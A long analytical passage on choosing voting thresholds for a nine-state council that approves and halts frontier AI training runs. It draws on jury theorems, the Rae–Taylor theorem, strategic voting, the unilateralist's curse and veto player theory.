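Simple majority gives each member the best chance of getting its way, about 64%. Under unanimity the chance falls to about 50%, the same as a coin toss. More generally, Taylor (1969), in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*, proved what is now called the Rae–Taylor theorem, that under these assumptions no other threshold does as well as simple majority.

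The theorem is a good argument against requiring supermajorities out of habit. But it assumes that all disappointments are equally bad. That is doubtful for frontier AI, because an unwanted deployment could do far more damage than an unwanted delay. Rae recognised that conservatives would worry more about unwanted change than unwanted stability.

It is easy to adjust the calculation for this. Suppose an unwanted deployment is *w* times as bad for a member as the failure of a deployment it wants, and leave decision costs aside. Raising the threshold from *k* to *k* + 1 prevents an unwanted deployment when exactly *k* of the other eight are in favour, and blocks a wanted one when exactly *k* − 1 are. The first of these cases is (9 − *k*)/*k* times as likely as the second, so the extra vote is worth requiring when

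*w* > *k*/(9 − *k*).

A threshold of five votes is best if *w* is between 0.8 and 1.25, and a lower one is best if *w* is below 0.8. As *w* rises, six votes are best until it reaches 2, seven until 3.5 and eight until 8. Unanimity is best only if an unwanted deployment is more than eight times as bad as a missed one. In a body of any size, the best threshold is roughly *w*/(1 + *w*) of the votes, so a two-thirds rule suits decisions in which wrongly acting is about twice as bad as wrongly refusing.

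The formula works for halts too. If an unwanted run is three times as bad as an unwanted stop, *w* is 3 for a motion to start and one third for a motion to halt. The best thresholds are then seven and three, which add up to ten. A drafter who counts both kinds of harm, and weighs them the same way before and after the start, gets matching thresholds automatically. The thresholds of eight and four in the earlier tables did not match because decision costs and the minority member's losses differed between the two votes.

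The assumption of independent voting also matters. In a footnote, Rae shows that three members of a committee of five can get their way more often if they first vote among themselves and then vote together. The Five Eyes states could do this in the council of nine. If deployment required five votes, any three of them could decide every question for the group, and each of the five would get its way 69% of the time instead of 64%. The other four states would get their way only half the time, because their votes would never change the outcome. With a threshold of six, the five would need at least one other state's vote to approve deployment.

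### Whether payments can rescue unanimity

The book already contains part of a reply. In the seventh chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock treat failing to act together, when acting would bring benefits, as a cost itself. They also say that decision costs should include the value of agreements that members never reach, so blocked action does count towards the total. The objection then applies to how drafters fill in the tables. If they count only meeting time and negotiators' salaries, they will greatly understate the decision costs of high thresholds, above all for halts.

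Buchanan and Tullock also argue that members can pay one another for consent. Suppose deploying a model would benefit eight members by 100 each and cost the ninth 300. The eight could pay the ninth 400 and still keep 400, so the motion could pass unanimously. If the winners could not afford to compensate the losers, the motion would do more harm than good. Without bargaining costs, then, unanimity would block only such motions.

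This reply works less well for halts. Who pays whom depends on the reversion point. In Buchanan and Tullock's example of a smoking factory chimney, the neighbours pay taxes to subsidise the owners' new equipment, because the factory may go on smoking until everyone consents to a change. If halting a run took nine votes, the states that feared it would similarly have to pay those that wanted to continue, and might not have time. No later payment could make up for a catastrophe. People in countries outside the council might bear much of the risk and would have no vote to sell.

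*The Range and Extent of Collective Action*, a later chapter, concedes that unanimity also fails when the issue is redistribution, because it would stop transfers between members too early. The chapter gives a more favorable account of vote trading, which lets a member that cares strongly about one issue win over members that care less. Eldar's *Vote-Trading in International Institutions* finds that states already trade votes widely and with little regulation, often in deals between rich and poor countries. Such trades may help everyone when the motion is about dividing revenue. But a state that sells its vote on deployment keeps the whole payment, while the other members and the rest of the world share the added risk.

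### How later models changed the cost curves

The economist Joel Guttman proposed in 1998 to judge voting rules by the Kaldor–Hicks criterion, according to Dougherty and colleagues. A change meets this criterion if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, whether or not they do so. Unanimity does badly by this standard when compensating losers is impractical, because one uncompensated loser can block a change that would benefit the group overall.

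In earlier work, Dougherty and Edward replaced Buchanan and Tullock's sketched curves with probabilities. As the threshold rises, the chance that a proposal passes stays close to one over a range of low thresholds, drops sharply, and then stays close to zero over a range of high ones. External costs follow the same pattern, so several thresholds below unanimity may protect members almost equally well. This effect appears on a small scale in the council of nine, where the chance of being outvoted is already below 4% at seven votes.

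With Ragan, they simulated an assembly of 100 voters in three groups: one that tends to lose from a proposal, one that tends to gain, and one in between. If the assembly votes once on a single proposal, external costs are roughly zero for any threshold above 55. If it can keep revising the proposal until one passes, the best threshold depends on how quickly the revisions improve it. When each round makes the proposal better for everybody by the same amount, a typical voter does best with a threshold of 95. When the improvements shrink from round to round, the best threshold is 82. Both thresholds are much lower if each round costs ten times as much. So a drafter should ask whether another month of negotiation would make a deployment plan safer.

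A higher threshold can even raise external costs. In one simulation, each new proposal was better for half the voters and worse for the other half. Under lower thresholds, an early, mild version passed. With thresholds between about 40 and 50 votes, losses built up until a harsher version passed, and above 50 nothing passed. In another simulation, one group consistently underestimated its gains and, under high thresholds, blocked proposals that would have benefited everyone. Dougherty and colleagues assume voters do not change their behaviour to suit the rule, so these results leave out hard bargaining, which would raise the cost of high thresholds further.

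### How the trade-off fits international organisations

Buchanan and Tullock assume that people choosing a rule cannot tell whether they will usually win or lose under it. They warn that the model has little relevance where members can predict permanent coalitions, as governments often can. In an AI council, the state that hosts the leading companies would expect to favour most training runs, while a state with no large laboratory might expect to oppose many, so they would prefer different thresholds. The theory's assumption of unanimous agreement on the rules themselves does fit treaties well, because no state has to sign a charter it dislikes.

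Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, apply the trade-off to states. They find every major voting system unsatisfactory, and blame this less on the great powers than on the difficulty of allowing efficient decisions while protecting members' interests. In theory, they prefer quadratic voting, in which members buy votes at a total price that rises with the square of the number bought. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal literature review, summarises their predictions. They expect states with similar interests to choose lower thresholds, because these states have less to fear from one another. They expect the same of states that give more weight to the future, which tend to be richer.

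The best data on which voting rules states choose come from Blake and Payton's *Balancing design objectives* (2015), which collected the founding rules of 266 intergovernmental organisations created between 1944 and 2005. According to Forethought's summary, about 45% used majority voting, 35% unanimity and 20% weighted votes. Unanimity was more common in small organisations. In Blake and Payton's model, the chance that an otherwise typical organisation uses unanimity is about one half with five founders, one quarter with fifteen, and close to zero with more than forty. One would expect this if decisions take more time and effort when more states must agree. Working on security raises the chance of unanimity by 48 percentage points, which fits the idea that states want more protection when a bad decision could do them more harm.

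The data support the broad trade-off better than they support any particular number. Blake and Payton put simple majorities and supermajorities in the same category, so their results do not show whether six votes are better than seven. They also record the rules founders were willing to sign, which may not have worked well. The predictions also conflict for a council like the one in the example. Posner and Sykes's account favours a lower threshold because the members are rich allies, but the council is small and would deal with security, and both features are associated with unanimity in the data.

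Requiring consensus can also delay decisions. According to Gould (2016), slow trade negotiations led to calls in 2014 for the World Trade Organization to reform its consensus procedure, while others warned that a change could damage its legitimacy.

States may also choose unanimity because nobody can force them to obey. Maggi and Morelli's *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* models countries that follow a collective decision only if it is in their interest, and finds that unanimity is the best rule under a wide range of conditions. A council that wants to let three members halt a run against the wishes of six therefore needs a way to enforce the halt, such as control over the data centre, because the six may not comply voluntarily.

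The right to leave can make lower thresholds more acceptable. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans found that organisations founded between 1945 and 2014 were more likely to have exit clauses if they decided by majority or weighted voting than if they decided unanimously. They interpret these clauses as insurance for weaker states that others might outvote. Leaving a joint laboratory would protect a state only partly. The state could stop paying for a model it considered dangerous, but an accident could still harm it if the remaining members deployed the model.

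## Adjusting for mistakes: jury theorems and strategic votes

The calculations so far assume that each state knows what it wants. The nine may want much the same thing from a vote on a frontier model's safety, however, and disagree about the facts. None would gain from a catastrophe, but some may find the test results reassuring while others don't. The vote then combines nine judgements, and the best threshold depends on how often members judge wrongly and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

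### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, published the first theorem about such votes in 1785. It concerns a group that decides by simple majority between two options, one of which is correct, as when a jury convicts or acquits. The philosophers Goodin and List (2003), in *Special Majorities Rationalized*, set out its two assumptions:

- Competence: every member has the same chance *p* of voting for the correct option, whichever option that is, and *p* is above one half.
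- Independence: given which option is correct, one member's mistake makes nobody else's mistake more likely.

Under these assumptions, a group becomes more likely to reach the right answer as it grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* calls this the first and simplest of a family of results that differ in the type of choice, the voting procedure and the assumptions about the voters.

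Suppose each member of the council is right about a model's safety 70% of the time. Three such members voting by simple majority would be right 78% of the time, and nine would be right 90% of the time. If each member were right only 40% of the time, a majority of the nine would be right less often than a single member, only 27% of the time.

### How many votes it takes to trust a model

Simple majority is the best rule in Condorcet's setting when the two kinds of mistake are equally bad and the two options are equally likely to be correct before anyone votes. Approving an unsafe model could be far worse than turning down a safe one, so the council needs stronger evidence than "more likely safe than not". Under Condorcet's assumptions, the council can calculate how many votes provide that evidence.

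Suppose *k* of the *n* members judge the model safe. A judgement of "safe" is *p*/(1 − *p*) times as likely if the model is safe as if it is unsafe, and a judgement of "unsafe" shifts the odds by the same factor in the other direction. The two kinds cancel in pairs, which leaves a margin of *k* − (*n* − *k*), or 2*k* − *n*. If *π* is the chance that the model is safe before anyone votes, the odds of safety after the vote are

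*π*/(1 − *π*) × (*p*/(1 − *p*))²ᵏ⁻ⁿ.

Let *B* be the gain from approving a safe model and *L* the loss from approving an unsafe one. Approval is worthwhile if the odds of safety are at least *L*/*B*. Taking logarithms and solving for *k* gives

*k* ≥ *n*/2 + ln[(1 − *π*)*L* / (*πB*)] / (2 ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))).

For the council of nine, with even odds at the outset, the formula gives these thresholds.

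| Loss ratio *L*/*B* | Members right 60% of the time | Right 70% of the time | Right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| 100 | Nine is too few | 8 | 6 |
| 1,000 | Nine is too few | 9 | 7 |
| 10,000 | Nine is too few | Nine is too few | 7 |

With 70% accuracy, a unanimous vote puts the odds of safety at about 2,050 to 1. If an unsafe approval would do 10,000 times as much harm as a safe one would do good, those odds are too low to justify approval under any voting rule, and the council needs better evidence before it votes.

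The threshold also depends on the odds, before the vote, that the model is safe. With a loss ratio of 100 and 70% accuracy, it falls from eight votes to six if similar models have been safe 90% of the time. If only 10% of them have been safe, it rises to nine.

The previous section's formula, based on members' interests, was stricter and required unanimity once an unwanted deployment was more than eight times as bad for a member as a missed one. Votes in that model expressed separate interests, so one state's loss counted against the other states' gains. In this section's model, votes are assessments of the same fact, and eight reassuring assessments can outweigh one worrying assessment many times over. A drafter therefore has to judge whether members will disagree mostly about what they want or about what is true.

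### What caution costs in safe models turned down

A high threshold also blocks many safe models. The next table shows how often the council would approve each kind of model if members were right 70% of the time. The last column gives the odds of safety if exactly that many members vote yes, again starting from even odds.

| Votes needed | Safe models approved | Unsafe models approved | Odds of safety |
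|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 9.9% | 2.3 to 1 |
| 6 | 73% | 2.5% | 13 to 1 |
| 7 | 46% | 0.43% | 69 to 1 |
| 8 | 20% | 0.04% | 377 to 1 |
| 9 | 4% | 0.002% | 2,050 to 1 |

If eight votes were required, the council would reject four out of five safe models. That may be the right choice if the loss ratio is 100, but member states would probably not pay for such a laboratory for long. Better judgement helps more than any change of threshold. If members were right 90% of the time, a six-vote rule would approve 99% of safe models and fewer than one in ten thousand unsafe ones. Spending on evaluations may therefore improve safety more than months of negotiating whether the charter should require seven votes or eight.

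### The matching threshold for a halt

The same reasoning gives the threshold for halting. Running the model is worthwhile only while at least *k* members judge it safe. Support falls below *k* as soon as *n* − *k* + 1 members judge it unsafe, so that is the best stop threshold. With 70% accuracy and a loss ratio of 100, the council should require eight votes to approve and two to halt. With a ratio of 1,000, it should require nine to approve and one to halt. The two thresholds add up to *n* + 1, the sum at which past decisions don't affect the outcome.

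This match depends on *L*, *B* and the members' accuracy staying the same. During a run, *B* tends to rise as the council pays more of the cost, and *L* may rise too as the model becomes more capable. The council will also have seen more tests, which may change its members' accuracy. A drafter who expects the loss ratio to grow during training should set the stop threshold for the later, more dangerous stages, or require fresh approval when those stages begin.

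### Members with different abilities and different blind spots

The formula assumes that all members are equally accurate, but some states have much better technical institutes than others. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, looked for the best rule for members who share a goal but differ in their ability to choose the right course of action. By the odds calculation above, the vote of a member with accuracy *p* should be weighted in proportion to ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A member that is right 90% of the time would then have about 2.6 times the weight of one that is right 70% of the time, and a member that is right half the time would have no weight. These weights may be quite different from weights based on money.

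Ben-Yashar and Nitzan (1997), in *The optimal decision rule for fixed-size committees in dichotomous choice situations*, derived the best rule in a more general framework that covers several earlier results. Unequal error rates matter a good deal for AI, because a safety test may miss a danger much more often than it raises a false alarm. Suppose members judge 95% of safe models safe, but also 50% of unsafe ones. They are about as accurate overall as members with 70% accuracy in both directions. However, a "safe" judgement multiplies the odds of safety by only 1.9, while an "unsafe" judgement divides them by 10, so one "unsafe" judgement outweighs three "safe" ones.

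With these members and a loss ratio of 10, the best thresholds are eight votes to approve and two to halt, instead of six and four. So before choosing a threshold, a drafter should ask the evaluators how often their tests are right and how often those tests miss dangers.

### Margins, open verdicts and linked questions

Goodin and List reach a similar result by starting from a standard of proof, the probability of being right that the group requires before it acts. If the standard is *c* and the two options are equally likely at the outset, the winning side needs a margin greater than

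log(1/*c* − 1) / log(1/*p* − 1).

A loss ratio of 100 corresponds to a standard of about 99%. With 70% accuracy, the margin must exceed 5.4 votes. If all nine members vote, the margin is always odd, so it must be at least seven, or eight votes to one.

Because the formula depends on the margin, the share of votes required should fall as the council grows. If ten more states joined with the same accuracy and independence, 13 votes out of 19 would supply the same evidence as eight out of nine, but a charter that fixed the share at eight ninths would require 17. This is a reason to restate the threshold when members join, though a weaker one if new members read the same reports as existing ones, because their votes then add much less evidence than the formula assumes.

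Goodin and List point out that a group can have any two, but not all three, of the things it might want from such a rule: a high standard of proof, the same standard for both options, and a decision whenever one option looks more likely than the other. Ordinary supermajority rules give up the equal standard. A group could instead leave the matter open when neither option meets the standard. In their example, a state licenses a mild drug if it is 90% sure that the drug works, bans it if it is 90% sure that the drug does more harm than good, and otherwise lets shops sell it without official approval.

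The council could similarly release a model fully if eight of its nine member states judge it safe, withdraw it if eight judge it unsafe, and otherwise keep it in restricted use. But restricted use is then the default, so it must be safe enough even for a model that seven states think is dangerous.

Goodin and List also describe how a body's votes on linked questions can contradict each other. Suppose the council votes separately on whether a model passed its tests, whether passing is enough for deployment, and whether to deploy. Three states answer yes to everything. Three think the model passed but that passing isn't enough. The last three think passing would be enough but that the model failed. Six of the nine say the model passed, six say passing is enough, and six oppose deployment. To rule out such contradictions with *s* linked questions, each answer needs the support of more than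 (*s* − 1)/*s* of the members. For three questions, this is more than two thirds, or seven votes out of nine. A charter can also avoid the problem by having the council vote only on the final question.

### Why unanimity can let more unsafe models through

All of this assumes sincere voting, in which each member votes as its own evidence suggests. In *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer dropped that assumption and showed that jurors who all want the right verdict may have good reason to vote against their own evidence, and that requiring unanimity can therefore lead to more wrongful convictions.

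Suppose deployment requires all nine of the council's votes, members are right 70% of the time, and the two mistakes are equally bad. One member's test suggests the model is unsafe.

1. This member's vote makes a difference only if the other eight all vote yes. If any of them votes no, the model is blocked anyway.
2. The member should therefore decide as though the other eight had voted yes.
3. If they voted sincerely, there are eight reassuring results against its own worrying one, so the odds are 377 to 1 that the model is safe.
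4. The member should then vote yes despite its own test.
5. If every member always did this, eight yes votes would contain no information, and the member would be wrong to rely on them. In the symmetric equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing strategy, members with a worrying result vote yes about 77% of the time.

The council then approves 20% of unsafe models, compared with 10% under simple majority. It also approves only 52% of safe ones, compared with 90%. Feddersen and Pesendorfer found that as the jury grows, the chance of a mistake falls towards zero under every fixed voting threshold except unanimity.

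This is a strong argument against requiring unanimity when mistakes are equally bad, but few people would want unanimity then. With a loss ratio of 10, members with a worrying result vote yes 35% of the time under unanimity, and the council approves only 0.4% of unsafe models, compared with 2.5% under the best threshold of six votes. The main drawback of unanimity is now that it blocks safe models, since the council approves 14% of them instead of 73%. Strategic voting disappears when the ratio is between 377 and 2,050, because even eight reassuring results don't outweigh a member's own worrying one. Unanimity is also the best threshold in exactly that range.

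More generally, members who share a goal have no reason to vote strategically, against their own test results, when the threshold suits the loss ratio. With a threshold of eight and a loss ratio of 100, a member's vote decides the matter when seven of the others vote yes and one votes no. If its own test is reassuring, the count is eight to one and the odds are 377 to 1, above the loss ratio, so it should approve. If its test is worrying, the count is seven to two and the odds are 69 to 1, below the loss ratio, so it should refuse.

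Governments will differ over the loss ratio. Suppose the state that hosts the leading companies puts it at 10 and a more cautious state puts it at 1,000, under the same threshold of eight. If the rest vote sincerely, the host should vote yes even after a worrying test, because odds of 69 to 1 are above its ratio of 10. The cautious state should vote no even after a reassuring test, because odds of 377 to 1 are below its ratio of 1,000. Neither state's vote then depends on its test result, so the other members can't infer the result from the vote. Requiring members to share their results before the vote would preserve that information.

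### How people voted in the laboratory

*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested the prediction with groups of three and six people. The experimenters chose one of two jars, one representing guilt and the other innocence. In each jar, seven out of ten balls were the jar's own colour. Each participant privately drew a ball, and the group then voted on which jar the balls came from. Some groups decided by majority, and others needed unanimity to "convict". Some also held a straw poll first.

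When conviction requires a unanimous vote and there is no straw poll, the theory predicts that participants who draw an "innocent" ball will vote to convict 31% of the time in groups of three and 65% of the time in groups of six. Groups of six would then convict 19% of innocent defendants. If four votes were enough and everyone voted sincerely, they would convict only 7%.

Many participants voted to convict against their own evidence under unanimity, roughly as the theory predicts. But Guarnaschelli and colleagues found that, contrary to the theory, groups convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule. They could explain both results with a model called quantal response equilibrium, in which people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes, especially when the other option is almost as good. Under unanimity, one mistaken vote to acquit is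 enough to prevent a conviction.

This makes it less likely that a unanimity rule would let more unsafe models through. The same explanation suggests that the rule would block more safe ones, since a stray no vote can also stop a safe model. But the evidence comes from students drawing coloured balls, and governments with large staffs may make fewer careless mistakes and more calculated ones.

### Whether retrials and discussion restore sincere voting

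*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 1997) separately adds two features of real juries to the model: the possibility of a mistrial when jurors cannot agree, and limited communication between jurors. Under fairly general conditions, either feature makes sincere voting an equilibrium, and unanimity then avoids mistakes better than any other rule.

A mistrial removes the pressure to go along with the others because a dissenting vote no longer settles the case. The jury fails to reach a verdict, and another may hear the evidence. The council could copy this by requiring unanimity both to approve a model and to reject it, and ordering new tests after a split vote. However, reaching a decision could take many rounds. If each round used independent tests, all nine members would agree in about one round in 25 with 70% accuracy, and about one in 2.6 with 90% accuracy. Retrials are therefore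 practical for a council with good evaluations, but least practical where members' judgement is poor and they most need more evidence.

If members want the same outcome and share their test results honestly, they all have the same information and should vote the same way, so the threshold hardly matters. It matters more if sharing takes effort, because members may stop talking once they have enough votes, and a higher threshold could then bring out more evidence. But Feddersen told Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, that unanimity didn't seem to promote discussion as well as some people had thought. Feddersen also called the original model abstract and did not present it as a case for changing jury rules.

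States with different interests may hide unwelcome results or exaggerate welcome ones. A charter can reduce this problem by having the laboratory's evaluators send their findings to all members at the same time. Members then don't need to rely on one another's summaries, although this arrangement has its own drawback.

### When everyone reads the same evaluation

If nine governments rely on one evaluation, they can all make the same mistake. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2010) call the independence assumption "notoriously violated" and blame it for the misleading conclusion that large crowds are infallible. Under more defensible assumptions, they prove that large groups are fallible but still better than small ones. Their later handbook chapter, *Jury Theorems*, describes a tension between competence and independence, the two assumptions behind most such theorems. Sharing information makes voters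 more competent, but it also leads them to make the same mistakes.

Dietrich and List's *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (2004) covers the extreme case. To see how much this matters for thresholds, suppose one evaluation report points to the right answer 95% of the time, and the nine members interpret it independently, each correctly 72% of the time. Each member is then still right about the model roughly 70% of the time, as before.

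| Votes that the model is safe | Odds of safety with independent evidence | Odds with one shared report |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 to 1 | 2.3 to 1 |
| 6 | 13 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| 7 | 69 to 1 | 16 to 1 |
| 8 | 377 to 1 | 18.6 to 1 |
| 9 | 2,050 to 1 | 18.9 to 1 |

With a shared report, the odds can never rise above 19 to 1, because there is a 5% chance that the report itself is wrong. Going from seven votes to nine barely raises them. If the loss ratio is 100, even a unanimous vote isn't enough, although eight votes would be plenty with independent evidence. A second, equally reliable report with independent errors would help far more than extra votes. If both reports pointed to safety, the odds could reach 361 to 1.

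So when a body relies on a single evaluator, raising the threshold from seven to nine mostly gives members more chances to block models and doesn't protect much against a bad test. A better clause would require two evaluations by separate teams using different methods, and perhaps let some members commission their own. The councillors should also see the raw results, because nine governments that ask the same AI system to summarise the results would share any error in the summary.

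Partial sharing has a similar effect. If the Five Eyes states always adopted one joint assessment and the other four judged separately, nine votes would contain only five independent judgements. If each judgement were 70% accurate, a unanimous vote would give odds of 69 to 1 instead of 2,050 to 1.

### One state able to start, one able to stop

Independent mistakes cancel out in a majority vote, but they accumulate when any single member can act. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. In one of their examples, twenty countries can each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide that this would do more harm than good, but the twentieth disagrees and goes ahead. Even if all twenty have the common good in mind, the most optimistic one decides for everyone, and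 the more countries there are, the more likely one is to have badly overestimated the benefits.

In their model, each of *N* agents estimates the value of an action as its true value plus a random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If each agent has a chance *q* of wrongly seeing a harmful action as beneficial, the chance that at least one acts is

1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ.

Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent would act by mistake 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one acts is about 50%, and with nine it is 79%.

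If each of the council's nine members could start a run or release a model alone, and each were right only 70% of the time, at least one would wrongly approve an unsafe model in 96% of cases. Even with 90% accuracy, the figure would be 61%. A start threshold of one is therefore dangerous even among well-meaning states.

Bostrom and colleagues show that the same mathematics applies when any member can block an action. Their example is the UN Security Council veto, though they note that some vetoes reflect national interests rather than mistakes about the common good. If any one of the nine states could halt a run, they would wrongly halt a safe one 96% of the time if each state were 70% accurate, and 61% of the time if each were 90% accurate.

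However, equally likely mistakes aren't necessarily equally bad. Bostrom and colleagues note that the curse is more serious when an action is irreversible. A mistaken halt usually wastes some of the council's time and money, but a mistaken release may be impossible to undo. With independent votes, 70% accuracy and a loss ratio of 1,000, the formula still supports letting one state halt a run.

Requiring a second vote to halt a run can prevent many mistaken halts if members are accurate. At 90% accuracy, requiring two of the nine states to agree reduces the chance of wrongly halting a safe run from 61% to 23%, and the group would still almost never miss an unsafe one. At 70% accuracy, the chance of a wrongful halt falls only from 96% to 80%. Letting one state halt a run immediately, but ending the halt unless a second state confirms it, would keep the speed of a single-member halt and filter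 out some of its mistakes.

A state that can act alone can also correct for the curse. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to an auction, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated the prize, so a sensible bidder bids less than its estimate. A state about to start a run alone should ask how good the run is likely to be, given that eight others chose not to start it. In one version of their model, a single agent should act whenever its estimate is above zero, but with four agents, each should wait for an estimate of about 1, which is one standard deviation higher. A state about to halt a run should likewise consider that eight others saw no reason to. The same reasoning leads jurors to vote against their own evidence under a unanimity rule, and a state can overcorrect if the other eight haven't acted only because they haven't yet looked at the warning.

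Voting removes much of the need for this self-restraint. In the model, a majority vote comes close to the best possible result because it depends on the middle estimate, not the extremes. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that agents who could act alone should promote such a vote and accept the outcome.

A country outside the council that can train a comparable model may still act on a mistaken estimate. Goodin and List suggest that lower levels of government should settle matters that a higher body leaves open, which carries the same risk. That may work for policy on a mild drug, but if the council left a training run to each member's discretion, the most optimistic of the nine would decide for everyone.

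One objection to discouraging unilateral action is historical. Bostrom and colleagues concede that many advances came from people who defied their contemporaries, and that following the majority might not have improved history overall. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access presumably disagreed. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action too much for other reasons. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses their concession to argue that unilateral action is usually beneficial.

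The objection has some force for research and whistleblowing. It is weaker for deploying a frontier model, because a good record among actions whose harm was limited is little evidence about actions that could cause a global catastrophe. The objection also supports letting a single state raise the alarm. A charter can require many votes to release a model and still let any member publish a worrying test result without asking the others.

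## Checking for deadlock: counting veto players

A pair of thresholds can suit the members' losses and error rates and still leave the council deadlocked, because the nine states may disagree in ways that leave every motion short of votes. The states can check for this before signing the charter by using veto player theory, which the political scientist George Tsebelis developed to compare how easily governments can change their policies.

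### Veto players, winsets and the core

*Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) defines a veto player as an actor whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. An individual veto player is a single actor, such as a president who must sign a bill. A collective veto player is a body that votes, such as a chamber of parliament. If the council of nine required unanimity, each state would be an individual veto player. If it required seven votes, the council would be one collective veto player, and no single state would have a veto, because any seven votes would be enough. But if seven states formed an alliance that always settled its position in advance and refused to deal with the other two, each of the seven would gain a veto.

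In Tsebelis (2000), *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, each player has a preferred policy and supports any proposal closer to it than the status quo is. The winset is the set of outcomes that can defeat the status quo, and the core is the set of outcomes that nothing can defeat. If the status quo is in the core, its winset is empty and policy can't change.

Adding a veto player never enlarges the winset and may shrink it, because the new player can only rule options out. The size of the winset also depends on how far apart the players are. Suppose policy is a point on a line and currently stands at 8. A player at 3 accepts anything between −2 and 8, and a player at 4 accepts anything between 0 and 8, so they could agree on any point between 0 and 8. If the second player stood at 7 instead, it would accept only outcomes between 6 and 8, so the pair could make only a small change.

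Disagreement inside a collective player makes change easier under simple majority, because a divided body can form many different majorities, but harder under a supermajority rule, because the votes have to come from members whose views are further apart.

Tsebelis gives the example of the European Union, whose Council of Ministers used to decide by unanimity in practice, so every government had a veto. The Single European Act of 1987 brought in qualified majority voting, and the members completed the single market within five years. The voting rule probably wasn't the only cause, since the governments that signed the act also wanted the market.

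### The council on a line

Suppose the nine states disagree only about how strict the limits on the laboratory should be. They are numbered from 1, the most cautious, to 9, the most permissive, and each state's number is also the limit it prefers. If every change takes seven votes, a limit at 6 is stable because only three states want it looser and only five want it tighter. A limit at 8 is not stable, because seven states want to tighten it.

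| Votes to loosen | Votes to tighten | Stable limits | What could replace a limit at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | Anything between 2 and 8 |
| 6 | 6 | 4 to 6 | Anything between 4 and 8 |
| 7 | 7 | 3 to 7 | Anything between 6 and 8 |
| 9 | 9 | 1 to 9 | Nothing |
| 7 | 3 | 3 | Any stricter limit |
| 7 | 1 | None | Any stricter limit |

The fifth row shows that policy can still loosen from the strictest level anyone has proposed under a rule that makes loosening hard and tightening easy. With thresholds of seven to loosen and three to tighten, the same state is decisive in both directions, as in a yes-or-no vote on a run. Here it is the state at 3, and no motion passes unless that state prefers the result. Seven states can loosen a limit that starts at 1, and three can tighten one that starts at 8. Either way the limit tends towards 3, although whoever writes the proposals affects how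 quickly it gets there.

Under this rule, the third most cautious state therefore decides the limit. Whenever the two thresholds add up to ten, they determine which state decides. If loosening takes six votes and tightening takes four, it is the fourth most cautious state, and if they take eight and two, it is the second. If the thresholds add up to more than ten, a range of limits is stable, and if they add up to less than ten, no limit is stable.

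The charter would not name the deciding state, and the role can pass to another. If the state at 3 became as permissive as the state at 9, the state at 4 would decide instead, and if it became as cautious as the state at 1, the state at 2 would decide. So anyone who bribed or threatened the state at 3 could move the outcome no further than 2 or 4. Which state decides depends only on the order of the states, so a drafter doesn't need to measure how far apart they are.

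The drawback is that most members' opinions may not matter. If a reassuring test made the six most permissive states even more permissive, the limit would stay at 3. Symmetric supermajorities have a similar effect. *An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity* describes a seven-member legislature in which three members move so far right that they end up outside the old political spectrum. If amending the constitution takes five votes, only a tiny amendment can pass. If it takes six, none can, because the member whose agreement is needed has not moved.

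A wide core also gives more freedom to whoever carries out the decisions. Tsebelis argues that courts and officials can interpret a law as they like within the core, because the legislature lacks the votes to overrule them. If every change took seven votes, the laboratory's managers could treat a limit meant to be 3 as 7, and the council could not correct them. The council could correct them if tightening the limit took three votes.

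### When members vote on more than one issue

The council will have to decide several things at once, such as how much computation a run may use and how many people may use the model. With two or more issues, simple majority usually has no core, meaning that some majority can always replace one outcome with another. *An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity* shows this for seven legislators. In the same example, a core exists when change takes five votes, and a larger one exists when it takes six. If a council of nine requires seven votes for every change, some outcome is always stable with two or three issues, but with four the council may need to require eight.

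Even when the core is empty, there are limits on where one vote can move policy. Tsebelis uses a result about the "yolk", the smallest circle that touches every line with a majority on or to each side of it. Under majority rule, one vote can increase policy's distance from the centre of this circle by at most twice the circle's radius, which is usually small.

A stop threshold of three needs more care, because three states are well short of a majority. Suppose two states prefer a computation limit of 1 and an access limit of 4, and two others prefer the reverse. One state prefers 3 for both, and the remaining four prefer 6 for both. Both limits are now at 3. Loosening takes seven votes, and tightening takes three.

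| Motion | Votes needed | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Tighten both limits to 2.5 | 3 | 4 |
| Loosen the computation limit back to 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Loosen the access limit back to 3 | 7 | 7 |

After three valid votes, the council is back where it started and could repeat the cycle. The four cautious states pass the first motion because each gains more on the limit it cares about than it loses on the other.

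A drafter can prevent this cycle by allowing each motion to change only one limit. In the example, both limits then stay at 3. But members can then no longer pass a compromise that loosens one limit in exchange for tightening the other. If the charter allows such compromises, it should treat any motion that loosens either limit as a motion to loosen. Otherwise three states could pass a large increase in computation by attaching a small cut in access.

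### Which extra players matter

A new veto player changes nothing if its position lies within the core formed by the existing ones. Tsebelis calls this the absorption rule. If players at 3 and 7 must both agree, adding one at 5 has no effect, because the player at 5 will favor any change that both of the others favor.

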